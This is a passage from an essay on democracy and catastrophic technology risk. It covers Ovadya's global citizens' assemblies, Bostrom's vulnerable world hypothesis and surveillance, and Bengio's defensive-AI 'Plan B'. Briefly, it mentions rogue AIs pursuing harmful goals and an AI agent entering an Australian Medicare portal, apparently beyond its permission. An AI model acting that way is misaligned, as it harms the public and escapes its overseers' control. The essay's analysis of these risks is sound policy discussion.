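In *Reimagining Democracy for AI*, Ovadya suggests that the United Nations or a similar body could convene citizens chosen by lot from around the world to find points of agreement, for instance that nobody should train AI to help develop chemical or biological weapons. He hopes that deliberation can succeed where diplomats struggle, and offers it as a complement to ordinary negotiations. He admits that getting authoritarian governments to take part is a problem, but thinks China might agree. Parts of China have held representative deliberations, Chinese citizens joined a pilot of a global climate assembly, and such events do not directly threaten China's leaders as long as those leaders control how the proceedings and results are broadcast at home.

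That condition would make the idea much less attractive. Ovadya himself argues that an assembly earns legitimacy partly by letting the wider public watch people like themselves learn and change their minds. A Chinese audience would see only what the government chose to show. Members from China might also reasonably fear contradicting their government in front of foreigners, and a fair lottery would not remove that fear.

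About 17 per cent of the world's people live in China, so a globally representative assembly of 100 would include about 17 Chinese members. If they all voted as their government wished, a proposal it favoured would need only 34 of the other 83 votes for a majority, while one it opposed would need 51. Other authoritarian governments could influence their own citizens in the same way.

The idea is more promising for narrow questions on which governments and their people want the same thing. Dictators do not want terrorists to have engineered viruses, and an assembly that confirmed this shared interest could give negotiators some protection from criticism at home. It is least useful for deciding whether each side will accept inspectors in its own data centres, which is the question that matters most to the race. Citizens can recommend inspections, but the government that owns the data centres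 decides whether to allow them.

### One person in a million

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one. More exactly, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

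- states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns;
- no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake; and
- people and states have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a halving of world output that lasts more than a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

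His clearest example is "easy nukes", a hypothetical world in which anyone could build a nuclear bomb from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Cities in that world would not survive for long. Real nuclear bombs require several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, but AI could create a similar danger by helping an amateur through the difficult steps of making a virus.

Democracy expects a minority that loses a vote to accept the result, and police can deal with the few who do not. But Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction if it were easy, and that no threat of punishment would deter them. In a world of 8 billion that is more than 8,000 people, so a ban could fail even with the support of 99.9999 per cent of humanity.

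Better societies might produce fewer would-be attackers, but Bostrom estimates that halving their number would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many it would take to cause a catastrophe. If the number needed is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range spanning three to six powers of ten, halving the number of attackers covers only 0.3 of one power, or a twentieth to a tenth of the range.

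### Prevention and liberty

Bostrom argues that to stabilise a world with easy nukes, states would need to catch people while they are still preparing an attack. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers step in when it flags something suspicious. Covering the whole world would cost about $140 per person a year, which is less than 1 per cent of global output.

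Bostrom acknowledges that a system for detecting would-be attackers could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on others. Even a trustworthy system would accuse many innocent people. In a country of 300 million with 300 would-be attackers, a detector that catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand would flag about 300,000 innocent people, or roughly a thousand for every attacker. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would accept locking up a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. Reaching that ratio would require cutting the false alarm rate to one in ten thousand.

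A democracy might refuse to build a mass surveillance system because it wanted to stay free, but other countries would then have grounds for complaint. If one release of a virus could kill billions, a single country without effective prevention would endanger all the rest. Bostrom compares a state that refused because its constitution guarantees privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates, even if it were otherwise admirably governed. If the vulnerable world hypothesis is true in its worst form, the qualities that make a democracy good could also make it a danger to other countries.

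Less drastic measures than putting cameras on everyone may be enough if making a weapon still takes rare materials or skill. Bostrom suggests checking the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. An AI developer can similarly withhold dangerous biological knowledge from ordinary users. A democracy could adopt all of these measures, but they would not help with a weapon that anyone could make from household goods. They also fail if another country lets its laboratories sell to anyone, or lets a developer publish its model openly.

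### Bengio's Plan B

Bengio expects regulation to reduce, but not eliminate, the risk from what he calls rogue AIs, which pursue harmful goals whether or not people intended them to. Some countries will have weak rules, companies and armies will cut corners to compete, criminals will ignore the rules, and legislators may act too late. He therefore wants a "Plan B" of safe, defensive AI that could counter a rogue one.

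Bengio proposes that a network of non-profit laboratories in several democracies should build defensive AI, mostly with public money but independently of governments. The laboratories would share their results with one another but keep many of them secret from everyone else, so that attackers could not design around the defences. Their rules would forbid using the technology for military or economic dominance. If democracy collapsed in one country, or one laboratory created a rogue AI by mistake, the others would have AI of similar strength to oppose it. Bengio prefers this to leaving the most dangerous systems with a few licensed companies, because that would concentrate power.

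The plan spreads power well, but it relies on a defensive AI more capable than its opponents. That AI would have to be guaranteed to be safe, and Bengio says nobody yet knows how to build one that is. Secrecy would also make it hard for voters, or even most legislators, to tell whether the laboratories were following their rules. Some attacks favour the attacker however good the defence is, because people cannot manufacture and deliver billions of vaccine doses as fast as software can patch a computer.

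### Would a reformed democracy do the rest?

Reformers can still make a good case for the enabling claim. Nobody gains from a pandemic or an out-of-control AI, so politicians and voters share more interests here than on most questions. Democracies have also helped contain one such danger before, nuclear weapons. Bostrom partly credits treaties and other nonproliferation efforts for the fact that only nine states have them.

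Australia's response to the Medicare breach is good recent evidence. Within two months of OpenAI's email, the government had finished a review and accepted its recommendations. Parliament questioned OpenAI's executives, one of whom admitted that the company's response had not been good enough. After a senator asked for them, a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and messages, which included evidence of the government's own delays. An authoritarian government could have hidden all of this from its people.

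Australia also shows how a working democracy can choose badly. In November 2024 a Senate committee recommended a dedicated law on high-risk AI that would explicitly cover general-purpose models (Parliament of Australia, *Final report*, 2024). The government preferred to rely on existing regulators, advised by a new AI Safety Institute (Australian Government, *Keep Australians safe*). In December 2025 it paused its plans for mandatory safeguards while stressing a possible $116 billion economic gain (9News, *Australia to 'Accelerate' Broad Adoption of AI Under New National Plan*, 2025). Six months later the agent entered the portal, and the new institute was among the bodies that learned of the breach only nine days after OpenAI's email. By then the government had changed its mind about regulation, having announced an AI framework in July, before it knew of the breach (Albanese Government,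 *AI in Australia's interests*, 2026).

An earlier law might not have stopped an agent run by an American company, but it could have given Australia a right to prompt notice. The government had received the advice through the proper channels and turned it down for a respectable reason. A citizens' assembly might have decided differently, or it might also have wanted the $116 billion. Voters can also knowingly accept a risk that falls mostly on people abroad, who have no vote.

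Australia was lucky that its warning did little harm. Bostrom doubts that the world can always wait for a warning. If scientists or bloggers revealed an easy way to cause mass destruction, governments might have only days or hours to respond, but the necessary defences take years to build. Even a clear warning doesn't guarantee action. Both superpowers accepted throughout the Cold War that a nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament.

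Finally, a democracy can recognise the danger in time and want to do the right thing, but have no remedy to adopt. Suppose a country has a 50 per cent chance of making the right decision about dangerous AI, a technical remedy has a 50 per cent chance of being ready, and the other countries that matter have a 60 per cent chance of cooperating. If all three are necessary and independent, the chance of success is 15 per cent. A reform that made the right decision certain would double it to 30 per cent, but failure would still be more likely than not. A better-governed country would probably also spend more on safety research and work harder at diplomacy. If that raised the other two chances to 70 per cent each, the overall chance would reach 49 per cent.
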